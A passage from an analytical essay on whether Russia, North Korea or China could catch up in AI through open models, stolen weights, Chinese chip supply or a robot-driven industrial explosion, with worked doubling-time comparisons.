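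The Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, argued in a report covered by Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026) that open models suit a country short of compute and that Russia could learn from China how to run AI on a mix of different chips. In September 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said Russia's own models were only about half a year behind China's and blamed the gap on computing power, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). Gref runs the company that makes the leading Russian model, so his estimate is probably favourable.

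Companies could also stop publishing open models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents these models as China's help to less developed nations and reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the main American sharing site over a year. But each company decides whether to publish. Alibaba promised in August to release the weights of its top model, Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it offered a preview of the next one, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription and announced no plan to publish it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. A company that had built superintelligence would have far stronger reasons to keep it private, and Beijing might require it to.

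A small state would keep any model it had downloaded, because nobody can take it back. But it would still be behind its rivals, which can download the same model, run many more copies of it, and use better, unpublished models.

### Stealing a leading model

A thief who gets the weights of a frontier model skips the final training run and all the trial runs before it. That would remove a lag of several months for China, and of years for Russia or North Korea. Running the model need not take much hardware. According to a rumour passed on by scaling01, Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would fill 5 TB, so three servers with eight B300s each could hold a copy.

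A state that stole a model could still run only as many copies as its chips allowed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI had enough compute in 2025 to run about seven million digital workers with GPT-5's abilities. That is around four for each H100e OpenAI had at the end of the year. At the same ratio, North Korea could run 28,000 digital workers if it had 7,000 H100e, while OpenAI's forecast compute for late 2026 could support 28 million.

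For hacking or weapons design, 28,000 copies may be plenty. A state can look for flaws in an enemy's software without outnumbering the enemy's AI systems everywhere. But defenders would have a thousand times as many copies looking for the same flaws, and could repair the software first. Larger models would reduce the number of copies on both sides.

A stolen model also becomes outdated, and quickly if the leading company's effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. To improve the model, the state that stole it would need chips for experiments and training, but a shortage of chips was its reason for the theft. The state could steal a newer model, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

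Research methods may be more useful to steal than weights, because they improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Some methods can also be partly worked out from published results. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing to answer, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. China would gain most from stolen methods, since it has enough chips to use them.

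*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security against theft. The highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND thought companies would need years and government help to reach it. The study is more than two years old, and outsiders can't easily tell how far the companies have progressed since.

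Stealing secrets may get harder if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people would know anything worth passing on. But states would try much harder to steal a superintelligence than they have tried to steal a chatbot. It seems unwise to assume that a leading company could keep its model weights from China for years. If China got them, the American advantage would mainly be having more chips.

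### Help from China

China is the only US adversary with enough compute to share. It already supplies many of the engines, antennas and modems in Russian drones, and traders in China reportedly buy graphics processors for North Korea. There is little public evidence that Chinese AI chips are going to Iran.

Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reports that Gref told Russian state television during President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that Sberbank hoped to use Chinese chips for its GigaChat model. Russia can't make its own, and its most advanced chipmaking plan aims for 65 nm by 2030, about 25 years behind the leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

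Official AI cooperation between Russia and China so far looks more like a university partnership than an arms programme. A Sberbank executive listed joint degrees, regulatory talks and shared products as examples of it in Gazeta.ru's *В Сбере отметили рост академической и регуляторной кооперации России и Китая* (2026). The two governments set up an expert council in November 2025 to work on ethics, standards and industrial uses. Sberbank and a Shanghai institute also plan a joint centre with research projects, internships and an exhibition, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер и Шанхайский институт ИИ создадут совместный ИИ-хаб в Китае* (2026). None of these plans mentions a supply of chips.

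China has a reason to keep its chips, because its own companies don't have enough. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth of Ascend 950PR chips, Tom's Hardware reports. On 16 November DeepSeek began limiting free use so that it could serve paying customers. MiniMax's founder gave his company's newest model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*.

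China could still spare a modest number of chips for Russia. Global Times reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That is about 2% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Russia could train a respectable model on a similar cluster, but not one near the frontier. Even a tenth of the AI chips Huawei makes this year, about 88,000 H100e, would provide little more than 1% of the compute OpenAI is forecast to have.

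Pooling would help China even less. The money Russia reportedly spent on imports from India could have bought about 9,000 H100s, which would add 0.3% to the compute that Chinese users can reach. Russia could also offer electricity, which China doesn't need, and recordings from the war in Ukraine, which the Chinese military might value more. The UAE could contribute far more chips, but Washington would then stop supplying it.

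Beijing may also not want its partners to be too capable. A Russia or North Korea with its own superintelligence would no longer depend on China, and could start a crisis that China didn't want. The Soviet Union and China withheld reactor technology from North Korea for a similar reason. Chinese companies that supplied these states would also risk American sanctions.

Beijing could instead build a superintelligence, keep it on Chinese computers and let its partners use it over the internet. They would then need neither chips nor weights. But Beijing would see what they asked the system to do and could cut them off at any time, much as Washington can cut off the Gulf's chips. Russia might accept that for medicine or engineering, but it seems less likely to run its nuclear forces that way.

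### Factories that build factories

The industrial route would enlarge the economy itself. Once robots can do every job in making robots, they can build more factories, which make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes three stages.

In the first, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them as they worked while replanning the whole factory. Forethought estimates that workers could each produce about twice as much, because the best workers in a firm now produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds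 to about ten.

This estimate is probably too high for the first few years. Top firms often have better machines and more valuable products as well as better managers, and AI advice can't immediately supply the machines or products. Doubling the workforce also depends on large numbers of office workers accepting factory jobs.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. No single robot would copy itself. A whole network of factories would make the parts, the tools and the machines that make the tools. Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways:

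- American manufacturing produced value equal to about 48% of its physical capital in 2022. If factories made only more factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better control by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four, while construction delays would lengthen it.
- A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, could do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and free AI planning might halve that.

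Both methods give a doubling time of about a year or less, although another passage in the same note gives "a few years". The world's most recent doubling of its robots took six years. According to Epoch AI research cited by 80,000 Hours, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 would make the economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it every 2.6 years.

Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings each time, 100,000 robots with an initial doubling time of one year would become 800,000 after three years, 6.4 million after four and a half, and about 51 million after five years and three months. In Forethought's third stage, very small machines would build things even faster. Forethought notes that small living things such as fruit flies can double their numbers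 in days, and that small objects can take in materials faster because they have more surface area relative to their mass. Neither point shows that anyone could build such machines, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

#### What could slow it down

Raw materials could limit how fast self-building factories multiply, because a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. If robot production doubled every year, demand for copper or magnets would grow a thousandfold in ten years. Forethought guesses that materials won't be a bottleneck, because shortages have never capped economic growth for long, but past economies took decades to double and had time to find substitutes. Energy also limits how fast production can double, since a present-day solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it.

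Components are a more immediate problem, because the whole network can grow only as fast as its slowest part. 80,000 Hours calculates that the world's car industry, which makes 135 billion kg of vehicles a year, could instead make about a billion 80 kg robots, even if conversion halved its capacity. That is more than 50 times the number Denain and Rivière put near the upper limit for 2030. Car plants have the space and the steel, but they don't make precision gearboxes or chips. Chip factories are probably the hardest part to copy. A fully self-building Chinese economy would also have to make its own EUV machines or do without them.

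Permit requirements for mines and factories could slow things further, as could opposition from workers or voters who might lose their jobs to robots. Authoritarian governments can override such opposition more easily, and China already builds factories faster than most Western countries. This may be where authoritarian rule helps most. But a government can't make a gearbox factory work by ordering it to, and a state that ignores safety may lose a lot of expensive machinery.

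### An AI lead against an industrial lead

Suppose China makes 95% of the world's humanoids and a rival bloc makes the other 5%, one nineteenth as many. The rival has better AI and doubles its output every 8 months, while China doubles its output every 12. To catch up, the rival needs log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 more doublings than China. It gains 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/24 of a doubling each month, so catching up takes 4.25 × 24 = 102 months, or eight and a half years. If China starts at 51,000 humanoids a year, each side would by then be making about 18.5 million a year.

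| Rival doubles every | China doubles every | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12 months | 8.5 years |
| 8 months | 10 months | 14.2 years |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4.2 years |
| 3 months | 12 months | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 8 months | Never |

An army consists of all the robots built so far, so a rival that matched China's output would still have fewer robots. In the 8-and-12-month case, it would need about another 14 months to match China's total.

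The time needed to catch up also depends on the starting point, which changes if industrial robots are counted instead of humanoids. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States 34,000, according to CFR. From there, an American industry with the same growth rates would need 6.2 years to catch up. All countries other than China together installed about 250,000, so as a bloc they would need about six months. A bloc of only the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea would need longer.

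These calculations assume that the rival keeps its better AI indefinitely. Suppose instead that it doubles its output every three months, but only for the six months that China needs to copy the AI. The rival's output doubles twice while China's grows by 41%, which shrinks the gap from nineteenfold to just under sevenfold. If both then grow at the same rate, the gap remains just under sevenfold. To close the original nineteenfold gap in six months, the rival would have to double its output every five and a half weeks.

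#### The case for the AI leader

Forethought's paper on outgrowing the world explains how a lead in AI could be decisive. If growth keeps accelerating, a country's output might follow Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. A country with more starting output then grows faster. When the formula gives infinite output for one country, a country that started half as large has only doubled its output. Physical limits would take effect long before then, but the leader could already be far ahead.

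Trade complicates this, because other countries could combine into an economy larger than the leader's. The leader, or its bloc, therefore needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. Forethought says that Britain's industrial revolution raised its weight in the world economy about eightfold, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70% of world output.

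The intelligence explosion would also probably come before the industrial one. AI improves faster than robots, and a company can copy a finished model millions of times at once, whereas a factory has to build each robot. The leader could have superintelligence while China was still making ordinary humanoids, and might use it to design much better machines, disrupt Chinese factories by hacking, or find a military advantage that needs few robots. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* adds that the United States has better scientific and industrial data as well as more compute.

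#### The case for the larger industrial base

The opposite case is that a country behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the last century. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and robots to much of the world, at great cost to itself. Forethought is unsure whether the United States would do this.

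Forethought also expects most manufacturing after human-level AI arrives to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American AI might direct a plant in Germany, but the plant would make its robots there, and those robots would build the next factory nearby. By the same logic, Chinese factories with slightly worse AI could still make most of the world's robots. Rhodium Group points out that China also controls many of the magnets and batteries that its rivals' robots need.

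Which case is stronger depends largely on how fast output doubles. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead is worth 41% more output, which is far too little to offset a nineteenfold disadvantage, so the leader would need a head start of more than four years. If output doubled every month, just over four months would be enough. Forethought's own estimates suggest that the early doublings would take about a year, which favours China unless American companies get much further ahead in AI than they are now. But if superintelligence quickly invents a much faster way to make things, the number of factories each country has today will matter very little.

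Russia, Iran and North Korea would gain much less than China from either outcome. When every country grows at the same rate, the ratios between them don't change. A state with 1,000 robots when China has a million is ten doublings behind, or ten years at one doubling a year. It would also need the rest of the factory network, from chips to gearboxes, and somebody would have to sell it the first machines. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could afford these machines but would again have to ask Washington or Beijing for them.
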